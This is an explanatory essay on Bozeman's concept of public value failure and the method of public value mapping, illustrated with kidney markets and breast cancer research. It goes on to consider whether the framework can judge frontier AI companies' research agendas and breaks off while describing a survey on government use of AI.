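# Public value failure in frontier AI research

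## What is public value failure, and how does it differ from market failure?

Public value failure, a concept from public administration research, occurs when neither markets nor the public sector provide what a society needs to achieve its public values, which are roughly the things the society broadly agrees people are owed. Barry Bozeman (2002) proposed the concept in *Public-Value Failure* as a companion to market failure, the test policy analysts usually apply when they ask whether a government should intervene in part of the economy. Bozeman later applied it to science, to ask whether research delivers the social benefits its backers promise.

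### Market failure

*Putting value creation back into "public value"*, a 2022 paper on the economics of public value, gives the standard account of market failure, which starts from an idealised market. Markets allocate resources efficiently if every good that people want to trade has a market with publicly known prices, no buyer or seller is large enough to influence those prices, and supply and demand settle into an equilibrium. "Efficiently" here refers to Pareto efficiency, which means that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If one of the conditions does not hold, the market can leave possible gains unrealised, which economists call a market failure.

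Textbooks usually list four causes of market failure: externalities, public goods, monopoly and poor information. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the trade. CORE Econ's economics textbook gives the example of crop burning in North India, where farmers have about three weeks in October to bring in the rice. Burning the leftover straw is the cheap way to clear a field, but the price of rice doesn't include the harm to people who breathe the smoke. Public goods are goods that many people can use at once without using them up, or that a supplier cannot withhold from people who don't pay, or both. Private firms tend to supply too little basic research, a common example, because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Under monopoly, a single seller can hold back supply to keep the price high. Information is poor when one side of a trade knows much more than the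 other, as the seller of a used car often does.

Market failure began as an idea in economic theory and later became a practical rule. In their history of the idea, Marciano and Medema quote the economist Francis Bator's 1958 definition, in which a market fails when an idealised price system does not sustain desirable activities or stop undesirable ones. Bator judged desirability by the solution to a welfare-maximisation problem and asked whether a market could reach a Pareto-efficient result. In *The Failure of Market Failure*, Zerbe and McCurdy (1999) describe how an explanation of why government spending might be needed gradually became a full diagnostic tool, which analysts used to fix the exact scope and nature of intervention. They think the tool is conceptually flawed. One reason for doubt, which the 2022 paper also gives, is that the ideal conditions never hold in practice, so some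 market failure is always present. Another is that strict Pareto efficiency lets any single loser veto any policy. Economists therefore moved to a looser test, in which the gains to winners need only exceed the losses to others, and that test is one of the main justifications for cost-benefit analysis.

Economists also recognise that governments can make matters worse. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* that a poor market outcome is necessary but not sufficient to justify public intervention, because the analyst must still compare it with the likely defects of the public remedy. Such defects are usually called government failure, which is easy to confuse with public value failure. Government failure concerns the state alone and is usually still judged by efficiency, whereas public value failure concerns the market and the state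 together and is judged by whether people get what their society holds they should have.

### Why efficiency was not enough for Bozeman

In his 2002 article, Bozeman treats the market failure test as a useful guide to price efficiency but a poor one to the values at stake in public policy. The article's subtitle, *When Efficient Markets May Not Do*, comes from Bator, who warned in the 1950s that people might reasonably reject an efficient market in favour of another efficient arrangement.

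The definition of Pareto efficiency shows this gap. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be efficient, because helping anyone else would mean taking something from that family. The test also depends on prices, which reflect only what people are able and willing to pay, and people not yet born cannot pay for anything. Bozeman returned to the limits of economic models in *The Social Implications of Public Science Policy*, a set of slides from about 2007 for a workshop on the benefits of US agricultural research. He wrote that standard models have difficulty with goods that are public, that have no substitute, or that matter mainly to future generations.

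An economist could answer some of this by treating people's anger at an unjust distribution, or their concern for their great-grandchildren, as preferences that a good enough cost-benefit analysis could put a figure on. That figure would measure how much people would pay for fairness, but the dispute may be about whether they are entitled to it without paying, and Bozeman's approach starts with that entitlement.

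### What counts as a public value

Bozeman defines a society's public values as those that provide "normative consensus" about the rights and benefits to which citizens should and should not be entitled, the principles on which governments and policies should rest, and the obligations that citizens have to society, the state and one another.

Meyer (2011), in *The Public Values Failures of Climate Science in the US*, explains that a public value is one that people across a society widely recognise and that can serve as a basis for collective action. This consensus need not be universal, and it does not settle policy. Nearly everyone may agree that clean air and public health are good but disagree sharply over how to achieve them, or over what should give way when they conflict with something else. Not requiring universal agreement makes the concept usable, but deciding what a society agrees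 on still takes a good deal of work.

Public values are different from public goods. The term "public good" describes how a thing works in use, and a street light is one because it shines on everybody who passes. Public values concern what people are owed, which can be an ordinary private good. A dose of insulin is a private good, since only one patient can use it and a pharmacist can refuse to hand it over, yet a society may hold that no diabetic should go without. Public values also differ from public opinion in that they usually change over generations, while opinion polls can swing within weeks.

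Public value failure can also be confused with a rival theory, Mark Moore's account of public value. Many people in government know the phrase "public value" from *Creating Public Value*, the 1995 book about the job of the public manager by Moore, of Harvard's Kennedy School. In his "strategic triangle", a manager has to balance the value the organisation is trying to produce, the legitimacy and support that authorise it to act, and its operational capacity to deliver. *Making space for street sport*, a 2026 study of street sport facilities in Danish municipalities, uses the triangle to examine how publicly funded organisations create value for local communities and keep their support.

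The triangle deliberately leaves out a list of things that every society owes its members. Moore (2018), in *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, recalls that he didn't want the idea to get lost in abstract questions about what value is and who the public are, and that he doubted those questions had a useful general answer. Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, call this the "management improvement" approach and set it aside because it takes no position on which values count. A manager can use Moore's theory to run an agency better, but judging whether a whole arrangement of firms, agencies and laboratories is failing people requires criteria, which Bozeman tried to supply.

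### The criteria

The 2002 article had seven criteria. The slides of about 2007 added an eighth, imperfect public information, and Bozeman and Johnson proposed two more in 2015. The table gives all ten, with examples that only illustrate the definitions.

| Criterion | Version of the list | Public values are at risk when... | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values articulation and aggregation | 2002 | people lack working ways to state public values and combine them into decisions | In the 1950s a few long-serving committee chairs in the US Congress could hold up civil rights bills |
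| Imperfect monopoly | 2002 | private parties provide something that society holds government alone should provide | A mining company runs its own armed police force in a town |
| Benefit hoarding | 2002 | some people or groups capture benefits that ought to be widely shared | Landowners fence off the only path to a public beach |
| Scarcity of providers | 2002 | society recognises a need, but too few suppliers exist to meet it | In 2004 one of the two main suppliers of flu vaccine to the US lost its licence, and about half the expected doses disappeared |
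| Short time horizon | 2002 | decision-makers look ahead over too short a period for long-run values to count | Canada allowed heavy catches of northern cod until the stock collapsed, and closed the fishery in 1992 |
| Substitutability | 2002 | decision-makers treat a distinctive common resource as if something else could replace it, or money could make up for its loss | A developer drains an ancient bog and pays for a new pond elsewhere |
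| Threat to subsistence | 2002 | market transactions endanger people's basic means of living (the list of about 2007 adds threats to their dignity) | Merchants export grain from a region in famine |
| Imperfect public information | about 2007 | citizens cannot see enough to make informed judgements | Ministers draft energy policy in closed meetings with energy companies |
| Public sphere | 2015 | people cannot openly discuss public values and what to do about them together | Police break up public meetings about a planned dam |
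| Progressive opportunity | 2015 | social conditions deny people an equal ability to use their talents and pursue their goals | Local property taxes pay for schools, so poor districts have poorly funded ones |

Some of these differ from the market failures they resemble. Monopoly is the clearest example. In economics, a monopoly is a problem because there is only one seller. Bozeman's "imperfect monopoly" is nearly the reverse, because society wants the government to be the only provider and the problem is that someone else also provides the service. For example, a second army would not improve national defence by competing with the first. Information failure is closer to the economic version, as Bozeman notes, but it concerns citizens who lack the information to judge a policy rather than buyers who lack the information to judge a product.

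The wording also changed between versions. In 2002 most of the criteria's names described a breakdown. By about 2007 several described what should be protected, so that imperfect monopolies became "legitimate monopolies", benefit hoarding became "distribution of benefits" and scarcity of providers became "provider availability". Most of these changes matter little, but the subsistence criterion also changed in substance. The 2002 version concerned market transactions that threaten fundamental human subsistence. The later one adds human dignity, pays special attention to vulnerable people, and cites what the slides call the Belmont Code, a set of American principles for protecting people who take part in research. A practice that humiliates people without threatening their subsistence could therefore count as a failure under the later version but not the earlier one.

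Bozeman and Johnson added the public sphere as a criterion because they treat it as a precursor to the other values, since a democracy can hardly identify what its citizens agree on if they cannot talk about it. They distinguish the public value, which is open communication and deliberation, from the institutions that make it possible, such as town halls and online forums. A country could therefore have plenty of forums and still fail the criterion if nobody in them could discuss public questions freely.

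Bozeman and Johnson distinguish progressive opportunity from equality. They accept that people's lives will turn out differently because people differ in talent and experience, but they object to social conditions that give some people less chance than others to use their abilities. They think meeting the criterion usually means redressing inequalities with deep historical roots. Bozeman later applied a similar idea to research. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report that shaped American science funding, embraced the principle that there should be no favoured classes. *Public Value Science* (Bozeman, 2020) argues that events have falsified this principle, because in a very unequal economy science and technology reinforce inequality and sometimes widen it. The claim is sweeping, but it shows how research could raise total income and still fail the criterion.

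### A market in kidneys

In 2002, Bozeman used the market for human organs as his extended example. It is a good test because the economic case for such a market is strong.

Donors provide fewer kidneys than patients need. *Kidneys, Commerce, and Communities*, a philosophical defence of kidney markets, points out that the common cure for a persistent shortage is to allow a free market in the good. But in 1984, the US Congress outlawed markets in solid organs from both living and dead donors.

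Suppose that Congress had instead allowed the trade, and that the market worked as well as any market can. There are many buyers and sellers, so nobody controls the price. Surgeons explain the risks honestly, and courts enforce the contracts. A kidney is a private good, because only one patient can have it. The price rises until enough people come forward, the waiting list shrinks, and every seller would rather have the money while every buyer would rather have the kidney. An analyst would find no significant externalities, public goods, monopoly or poor information. By the standard test, the ban is the inefficient policy because it blocks trades that both sides want.

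Now apply the public value criteria to the same market. The people most willing to sell will tend to be those with the fewest other ways to pay a debt or feed a family, and they give up part of their body to do it. That is the threat to subsistence, and under the later wording the threat to dignity as well. If price alone decides who gets a kidney, the organs go to patients who can pay, and a society that holds life-saving treatment to be something everyone should share would call that benefit hoarding. (Substitutability fits less well. It is tempting to say that money cannot replace a kidney, but the criterion concerns common resources, and a person's kidney is not one.)

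An efficient market can fail in this sense because none of these problems comes from a defect in the market. Better information or more competition would make the trade run more smoothly, and more poor people might sell.

*Kidneys, Commerce, and Communities* disputes the verdict. It grants that a free and mutually beneficial exchange can still exploit somebody, which some economists deny. But it argues that the ban has tragic consequences and violates the liberty of buyers and sellers, and it suggests that foreign medical investment and global trade offer the best hope of non-exploitative markets in poor countries. On this view, much of the resistance to kidney sales comes from the psychology of belonging to a community, and people may be mistaking an attachment for a principle. The dispute is partly over facts, such as what happens to sellers afterwards, and partly over whether a widely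 shared objection to a trade is a reason to forbid it. The second question is hard for Bozeman's framework, which treats wide agreement as the source of public values. The economics textbook CORE Econ, however, lists kidneys alongside votes as things that perhaps nobody should buy or sell.

The criteria can show what is wrong with a kidney market without showing that a ban is the right answer. A ban does not end the public value failure. If patients die for want of a kidney, too few people are meeting a need that society has recognised, which is a scarcity of providers. The definition requires both the market and the public sector to fall short, so a critic of organ markets still has to say what would work better. Wang (2016) addresses this by analysing a transplantation system as a "moral market", a way of arranging the supply of organs that could create public value.

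### The grid

If an efficient market can fail the public, an activity can have market success without public success, or the reverse. Bozeman drew the four possible combinations as a grid.

| | Public success | Public failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Market success** | Commercialisation of the Internet | US medicine |
| **Market failure** | Polio vaccination | US climate science |

The two cases on the right come from Meyer. Large public investments in medical research led to major advances and an enormous industry, but costs climbed and Americans' health remained mediocre by the standards of other developed countries. When Meyer wrote, the US had spent more than $30 billion of public money on climate science over about twenty years. Under the law behind the research programme, this work was supposed to produce information that policymakers could readily use. A 2007 National Research Council review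 found that it had greatly improved understanding of the climate but had made inadequate progress in supporting decisions.

The two cases on the left are among Bozeman's examples, and their positions follow from the definitions above. Vaccination protects people who never paid for it, so a market alone would supply too little. Public programmes nearly eliminated polio from rich countries. Private firms spread Internet access quickly and gave many people a new way to communicate and learn. Someone who puts more weight on privacy or the health of public debate could reasonably move Internet access to the right.

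"Market success" is a looser idea in this grid than in economic theory. American medicine counts as a market success because it is profitable and innovative, even though it is full of the information problems that economists count as market failures. Meyer classifies climate science as a market failure just because the public sector pays for it. The grid's distinction between public value success and failure is therefore more informative than its distinction between market success and failure. An activity's public value classification can also change over time. Bozeman lists tobacco sales separately for 1950 and 2007. Cigarettes sold well in both years, but by 2007 their harm to smokers was widely known.

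The same questions apply to any activity with a public purpose, including research on artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work to build their successors. A research agenda is the set of problems a laboratory or field chooses to work on and the order in which it takes them. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals people intend), evaluation (testing what it can and will do) and interpretability (finding out how it works inside).

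## How is a public value mapping carried out?

Public value mapping is a method for judging whether people can reasonably expect a body of research to produce the social outcomes that justify its cost. Research evaluators more often count papers and citations or estimate economic returns, usually for one project at a time. An analyst who maps public values studies a whole field, starting with its purpose. Bozeman and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University led a project to develop the method for the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research centre. Their summary, CSPO's *Public Value Mapping*, focuses on which public values justify a given science policy and how capable that policy is of advancing them.

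### The twelve operations

In the slides of about 2007, Bozeman divides the work into twelve operations:

1. Choose, provisionally, a field of research and the social outcomes it should affect.
2. Find public values that someone could measure.
3. Sort the values into ends and means, and into higher and lower ones.
4. Set measures for the values, using sources such as statutes and mission statements.
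5. Identify the researchers and map the "research ecology" around them.
6. Identify the problems the researchers are trying to solve, and link these to social indicators.
7. Draw logic models that connect the public values to the research.
8. Choose techniques that could test the causal paths in the models.
9. Turn the models into hypotheses.
10. Test the hypotheses and, where they fail, look for other models.
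11. Write up the findings.
12. Recommend ways for the research to contribute more.

Sorting ends from means matters because an agency can do well on the means without getting closer to the end. For example, vaccines are a means to public health, but a health ministry that buys millions of doses and leaves them in a warehouse does not improve public health.

A logic model is a diagram of the causal steps by which research is supposed to lead to a social outcome. For a new drug, the steps might run from a grant to a laboratory finding, then to a clinical trial, a licence, a prescription and a patient who lives longer. Drawing the diagram forces people to write down assumptions they might otherwise skip, for example that the patient can afford to see a doctor.

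### Public values in breast cancer policy

Monica Gaughan's *Public Value Mapping Breast Cancer Case Studies*, an early application of the method, follows a looser sequence than the twelve operations but includes most of the same steps. Gaughan, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked whether American breast cancer research could achieve the government's stated goals for it.

Gaughan took the public values from two pieces of government planning. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required federal departments to write strategic plans and say how their programmes would meet them. Separately, the Department of Health and Human Services drew up Healthy People 2010, the third in a series of ten-year plans for the nation's health. Gaughan found four objectives in them:

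- provide health and human services
- foster advances in the sciences
- increase the quality and years of healthy life
- reduce health disparities.

Services and science come from the strategic plan and describe what the department does. Longer life and smaller disparities are goals for the population, taken from Healthy People. Gaughan treats services and science as inputs to the population goals, so a cancer programme that produces excellent science still has to show progress towards those goals.

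An advantage of taking values from official documents is that anyone can check them. But as Gaughan acknowledges, the approach assumes that the democratic process behind a document makes its goals legitimate. A mission statement may reflect lobbying or an agency's own interests more than any agreement in society. The assumption is fairly safe for health, since hardly anyone objects to longer lives. Gaughan concedes that in most other areas of policy, what counts as a public value is a difficult question.

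Healthy People 2010 also supplied three indicators for breast cancer: the death rate, the share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis, and the share of women aged 40 and over who have had a mammogram within two years. Gaughan split the figures by race, because national averages could improve while disparities grew.

| | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, 1974–79 | 75% | 63% |
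| Five-year survival, 1989–95 | 86% | 71% |
| Death rate, 1989–96 | Fell by an average of 1.9% a year | Stayed at about 31.3 per 100,000 |
| Use of mammograms, 1987–98 | Doubled | Tripled |

Breast cancer survival improved for both Black and white women, but the gap grew from 12 to 15 percentage points. Death rates had been similar from 1973 to 1983, then diverged as white women's fell. Black women were more likely than white women to die of breast cancer even though they were less likely to get it.

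Some indicators are more informative than others. Mammograms are only a means of preventing deaths, and when Gaughan wrote, scientists disagreed sharply about how many they prevented. Black women's use of them tripled in roughly the period when their death rate barely changed. Five-year survival can also mislead. If a doctor finds a tumour two years earlier but the patient dies on the same date as she otherwise would have, she has still lived two years longer after diagnosis. The death rate doesn't have this problem, and it shows the clearest difference between the two groups.

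### Mapping the researchers and users

The "research ecology" in Bozeman's fifth step includes many people who are not scientists. Bozeman and Rogers (2002), in *A churn model of scientific knowledge value*, use the term "knowledge value community" for the people who demand, produce, evaluate and apply a body of knowledge. They think evaluators should judge a community's capacity to find new uses for knowledge rather than count its outputs, because nobody can predict what a finding will be worth.

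A public value mapping cannot adopt all of Bozeman and Rogers's theory, which holds that information has no value until somebody uses it and that the observer must stay neutral between uses. They accept that a crackpot design for a perpetual motion machine could therefore rank above a physics article that nobody uses. Gaughan kept the focus on a community's capacity but dropped the neutrality, because the aim was to find out whether the community being studied could reduce deaths and disparities.

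The biggest member of the breast cancer community was the National Cancer Institute, which spent $629 million on breast cancer research in fiscal year 2002. It is part of the health department, but it could send its budget request straight to Congress. Gaughan argues that this let the institute set its own priorities without much regard for the department's goals. Gaughan therefore looked at what the institute actually funded.

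In October 2002 the institute had 2,826 breast cancer projects, which made 3,991 entries because some projects fell into more than one category. Biology accounted for 26% of the entries, the causes of cancer for 24%, treatment for 20% and detection for 14%. Another 10% went to a category covering cancer control, survivorship and outcomes, and only 7% to prevention. Even within prevention, two of the six priority areas were preventive drugs and vaccines. Gaughan assumes that improving a population's health takes research at every level, from molecules to social groups and environments, and by that standard the portfolio was lopsided.

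These percentages are rough, because they count projects rather than dollars, and a project on the causes of cancer might concern diet or pollution as easily as genes. But an independent case supports the same conclusion. Congress was unhappy with the institute's response to breast cancer campaigners, so it set up a separate research programme in the Department of Defense, partly to break the institute's hold on scientific priorities. The programme received about $1.2 billion from 1992 to 2001. In 1997 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found that the programme had also concentrated on genes, cells and molecules, although a 1993 report had recommended a broader range. Gaughan attributes this to new funders looking to the institute for guidance and drawing on scientists who had built their careers under its peer review system.

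Some funders did broaden the field. California used tobacco taxes to pay for research that included health services and the social side of the disease. The Avon Foundation, the charitable arm of the cosmetics company, required the researchers it funded to include under-represented groups, so they had to deal with transport, translation and child care. In 2001 it gave the National Cancer Institute $20 million to get more people from these groups into clinical trials.

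Gaughan overreaches in treating the growing number of funders as a sign of the institute's "public failure", because breast cancer had also become a popular cause and companies had found that pink ribbons were good for business. The Defense Department's experience supports the narrower and more useful conclusion that a new budget may not change what a field studies if the same kind of scientist still chooses the projects.

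### Logic models of cancer research

Bozeman's slides give three successive logic models for American cancer research. The earliest, for 1948 to 1971, has only two boxes, one for basic science and one for "unspecified positive outcomes". Its backers assumed that government funding for good science would lead to something good.

President Nixon's War on Cancer brought a second version, which Bozeman calls the "corporate" model. It has the definite goal of lowering cancer rates and adds comprehensive cancer centres to basic science. The contemporary model adds translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, and applied research, including studies of behaviour and whole populations.

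Bozeman marks gaps even in this fuller model, including access to health care, the mix of research capacity, and work that is not about disease or molecules. The omission of access is understandable because it is not a research activity, but a treatment lowers the death rate only among women who receive it. If poorer women reach a doctor later, or cannot pay, better treatment could raise survival in every group and still widen the gap between groups, which is consistent with the survival figures.

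### What the study can show about cause

Gaughan's study covers the values, the indicators, the community and the recommendations, but it has no equivalent of steps 8 to 10, in which the analyst tests the causal paths. It compares the indicators with the research portfolio but does not separate the effect of research from that of insurance, income, screening, or differences in the tumours, so a pattern that fits does not demonstrate that research caused the outcomes. The study also provides no way to estimate how many women would have lived if the institute had moved, say, $100 million from cell biology to prevention.

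The study can still support a judgement about the research's capacity to do what was promised. If a government says that research will reduce disparities, but very little of it looks at why disparities exist or how to reduce them, the promise is hard to believe, even without knowing exactly what caused the gap in death rates.

Gaughan sometimes claims more than this, for instance that the evidence shows biomedical interventions do little for the population's breast health. Gaughan's own figures make that doubtful. White women's death rate was falling and survival was rising in both groups, and Gaughan says better treatment may be part of the reason. The evidence that research was serving some women better than others is much stronger than the evidence that it was serving women badly.

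An analyst can also map a programme before it has results. Gaughan did this for the Georgia Cancer Coalition, which the state set up with money from the national settlement with tobacco companies. Black and white women in Georgia were equally likely to get breast cancer, but the death rate was 36.4 per 100,000 among black women and 25.9 among white women. DeKalb County, which was affluent and mostly black, had lower cancer mortality than the state average, so poverty may have mattered more than race.

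The Coalition planned to link researchers with clinics and patients across the state, and by August 2002 it had recruited 40 of the 150 scientists and clinicians it wanted. Gaughan liked the plan but noted that the board appeared to have no academic researchers, and that more than half its members came from the Atlanta area although much of the burden of cancer was rural. Georgia also hoped to attract biotechnology companies, and Gaughan warned that this could crowd out unprofitable research on the social causes of cancer. Gaughan advised tracking the mix of research from the start and broadening the board, both of which are much easier to do before a programme is established.

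### The *Minerva* case studies

The CSPO project extended the method to other fields, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. In March 2011 the journal *Minerva* published a special issue of six papers on it. In that issue, Bozeman and Sarewitz presented the method as a way to judge research before or after it is done, and as an alternative to the market failure thinking that had dominated science policy.

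One case concerned the use of nanomedicine, which relies on materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, to treat cancer. The researcher coded nearly 700 statements about values from several hundred public documents. In this analysis, equity was the end and translational research was a means to it, since poor patients can't benefit from a discovery that never becomes a treatment. Documents about basic research and documents about applying it expressed different values, with some notable disconnections between them. People at one end of the process can therefore promise equity in a policy while people at the other end work towards something else. The study covers only what people wrote, so it cannot show whether nanomedicine made cancer care more or less equal.

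Logar (2011), in *Chemistry, Green Chemistry, and the Instrumental Valuation of Sustainability*, compared conventional chemistry with green chemistry, whose promoters want chemists to consider health, safety and the environment when choosing and carrying out their research. Conventional chemistry had brought economic gains and served some public values. But Logar also found public value failures, caused by poorly stated values, too little attention to the long term, and inertia in a system that put too much weight on "science values". The values behind green chemistry were more coherent. The comparison is a little unfair to conventional chemistry, which had a long record to criticise, while much of the case for green chemistry rested on what it could do if implemented well.

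Meyer's study of US climate science, published in the same journal issue, found a variety of public value failures. Meyer used interviews, observation of meetings and official documents to identify five core public values behind the programme, then looked at how it made decisions. The programme's reasoning about how science would lead to social benefit was incomplete and often confused ends with means. The programme treated any advance in knowledge as good in itself, although Congress had paid for knowledge that would help people make decisions.

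In each of these fields, people justified research by one value and ran it, at least partly, by another. Climate scientists had a public mandate to be useful but managed their programme to advance knowledge. Chemists could point to benefits to society, but their institutions gave more weight to the values of science. Sponsors of breast cancer research promised better health for the whole population and chose projects largely through peer review by laboratory scientists. Meyer contrasts climate science with cases in which people substituted profit, assuming that whatever makes money is progress. Neither substitution requires bad faith. Papers and profits are easy to count within a year or two, whereas a fall in deaths may take decades and have many causes.

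### Lessons from the early work

Bozeman ended the slides with a list of lessons. Social indicators had been easier to find than expected. The logic models were harder, because research programmes rarely have one ready and the analyst has to "invent" it. This is a serious weakness, since a programme's managers can always reply that the analyst has faulted them for not following a plan they never had. Bozeman also thought the existing techniques for building these models were not very powerful. The work needed a team that knew methods, statistics and the policy area, and such a team was hard to coordinate when its members worked in different places.

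His last lesson was that the method was "not yet a stable methodological construct" and needed more fundamental work on values. The 2011 cases did not settle this, and the nanomedicine study called for better ways of testing the framework. CSPO's *New Tools for Science Policy*, a collection that includes public value mapping, calls the centre's work a "preliminary and inadequate answer" to the question of how to tell whether a society is doing the right research. The *Public Design Evidence Review*, a British government review of the literature, lists public value mapping among the tools that focus on process, and cost-benefit analysis among those that focus on outcomes. It concludes that research offers no definitive way to measure how the public sector creates public value.

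Bozeman's first advice was to choose fields with unified goals and public values that are easy to understand. Breast cancer research is close to ideal because almost everyone wants fewer women to die of the disease, and the government publishes the death rate. An analyst has a much harder job in a field whose sponsors disagree about the research's purpose or have never stated it.

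## Can the method be used on research run by companies?

Public value mapping, as CSPO describes it, starts from the public values that justify a science policy. Gaughan could look up the goals of American breast cancer research because Congress had made the health department write them down. Frontier AI research has no such document. Investors pay for most of it, and no legislature has decided what it should achieve. An analyst who wants to map a company's research therefore has to decide whether it has a public purpose at all, and then whose values to judge it by.

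Nobody appears to have published a study that applies all of Bozeman's criteria to the frontier laboratories' research agendas. But researchers have tried parts of his framework on patents, AI for farming and government use of AI, which gives some idea of how widely it can be used.

### Does a company need a public mandate?

One argument against applying the method to companies is that their research has no democratic mandate. *Public Value Accounting* (Moore, 2014) says that individuals' values can become collectively endorsed through democratic processes, and then guide how a government uses the assets its citizens own together. A company laboratory's chips and models belong to its owners. Voters did not ask them to improve public health or reduce inequality, so it is hard to see how they fail anyone by pursuing something else. The owners also have rights. People who put their own money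 into research can usually choose what to study, provided they obey the law, and few people would think it fair to audit a furniture maker's design department for its contribution to democracy.

These objections count against mapping more than against the failure criteria. Mapping compares research with the outcomes that were promised to justify it, so it requires that someone made a promise. The criteria don't, because they concern what people get from the market and the public sector together. Suppose no drug company studies a disease that mainly kills poor children, and no government pays anyone else to study it. The companies have broken no promise and their owners have acted within their rights, but the children still have no drug. The market and the public sector have failed together, and the remedy might be a public grant that requires nothing of the companies. Owners' rights therefore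 limit what a government may do about a failure, but they don't rule out that a failure exists.

Bozeman himself applies the framework beyond public programmes. *Advanced Introduction to Innovation and Public Values* (Nelson and Bozeman, 2025) examines innovation systems that run mainly through markets and private corporations, sometimes to the public's detriment.

A full mapping still needs a promise, and AI companies have made large ones. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the owners' financial interests. Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project* commits the company to "safe and beneficial AI" and to engaging with civil society to build it.

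Some of this is probably marketing, but an analyst can hold a company to a claim whether or not it was sincere. Government mission statements are not always sincere either. The bigger weakness of charters is that nobody outside the company had to approve the wording, and the company can often change it. "Benefit" is also so broad that almost any useful product would qualify. A charter can help an analyst judge whether a company is keeping its promises, but it is poor evidence of what a society thinks its members should have.

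Public funding is a firmer, though narrower, basis for applying the method to company research. In *Private and public values of innovation*, Ribeiro and Shapira (2020) studied 97 US patent documents in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to do new things. Only nine of the 54 owners were public universities or other public organisations, but 50 of the 97 inventions had received public funding. Frontier AI has also benefited from public money. Canadian research grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks long before companies wanted it, and in 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

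However, a grant gives the public a stronger claim to judge research than a contract does. A research grant pays for work towards a purpose that a public body has chosen, so taxpayers can reasonably ask whether the work served it. A contract buys a service, which does not give the government a say in what else the supplier researches. Public money could justify mapping a particular programme inside a company, but it is a weak basis for judging an agenda that investors now mostly pay for.

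The last argument for applying the method is that frontier AI affects everyone, including people who never use it. By itself, this is a reason to regulate products, as governments do with cars and medicines. For the argument to cover the research agenda, it must also be true that choices made in the laboratory settle many of the later effects, and that people can influence those effects more easily at that stage. John P. Nelson, a public policy scholar at Oregon State University, makes a similar argument in *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He writes that societies brought in regulation, standards and consumer advocacy for mass agriculture, pharmaceuticals, cars and plastics only after severe harm, and that they should move earlier with AI. Bozeman and Rogers's view that nobody can predict what a finding will be worth is an objection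 to this argument. But it is much easier to notice that a field has put nearly all its effort into one kind of problem than to predict the value of one result.

### Where the values would come from

If a company's own words are not enough, the analyst needs an outside source. Nelson finds public values in constitutions, major laws and court decisions, as well as in monuments, speeches and songs. The analyst can also use surveys, such as the one in *Public values* (Bozeman, 2019), which polled more than 2,000 US citizens to separate "consensus" values from "contested" ones. According to Nelson, more than 90% of respondents supported free speech, religious freedom, gender equality, equal civil rights, physical liberty and safety from physical harm. More than 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and safeguards for the interests of minorities.

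These figures are high for a country as divided as the United States, but the agreement was less solid than it looks. When Bozeman gave people short made-up cases in which they had to act on the values, their responses were inconsistent. The same can happen with free speech. In a national survey described in The Fulcrum, a US news site, 81% of Americans wanted to protect it "at all costs", yet most also thought that some speech was harmful enough to need limits. The wording of a question also affects how many people agree. When Gallup asked whether everyone has the right to free, nonviolent expression whatever their views, 80% agreed, 15% were neutral and 5% disagreed. Bozeman's definition of a public value does not set a percentage at which agreement becomes consensus, so an analyst has to pick one and defend it.

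Support for AI policies in polls falls well short of any plausible threshold. Axios' *A consensus Bill of Rights* (2026) cites a Vanderbilt poll in which 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, and a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 68% of people wanted government to regulate it for public safety. But these polls asked about a policy, while Bozeman's survey asked about broader values. A mapping should therefore treat safety as the public value and regulation as one disputed way to achieve it.

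Nelson and Bozeman offer a ready-made list of nine public values for judging new technologies:

- public health
- environmental health
- public safety
- national security
- civil liberties
- equal rights
- the rule of law
- democratic governance
- economic prosperity that is widely shared.

In the 2026 essay, Nelson argues that such a list is a better guide for AI than the ethics principles experts have agreed on, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Nelson points out that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but Americans disagree fiercely about affirmative action. Nelson is also unimpressed by the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and calls the risks "hyperbolic". That word prejudges how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous disaster when considering public safety, which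 a mapping would have to work out.

Nelson's list is not obviously more concrete than the principles it would replace. "Equal rights" is about as abstract as "fairness", and Nelson accepts that people disagree about what the values mean in particular cases. Nelson's stronger point is that laws and institutions back public values. For example, Americans' dismay at quack medicines and adulterated food led to the creation of the Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions have since given "safe" a fairly exact meaning for new drugs.

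AI has only the beginnings of such a record. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits spreading nonconsensual explicit images, whether real or made with AI, and Texas prohibits developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes. These laws deal with particular harms and give almost no guidance on whether a laboratory should work on, say, automated programming before medical diagnosis.

For questions like that, Nelson recommends deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it with one another and take time to decide what matters to them. Few people have settled opinions about research priorities for a poll to record, and views formed through deliberation change less than answers to a pollster. The drawback is that whoever organises the meeting chooses the experts and the reading. Deliberation could still be sensibly combined with the other sources. Laws and surveys could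 supply the broad values, and citizens could deliberate on what those values require of a research agenda. Charters would be used only to check whether a company keeps its own promises.

### An experiment on government use of AI

The most direct test of public value failure in AI so far concerns governments. For *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson surveyed 1,460 American adults in June 2019, recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of eight short descriptions of a local authority using a predictive algorithm. In four descriptions, the algorithm estimated a child's risk of abuse or neglect, and in the other four it estimated whether a defendant would miss trial if released without bail.

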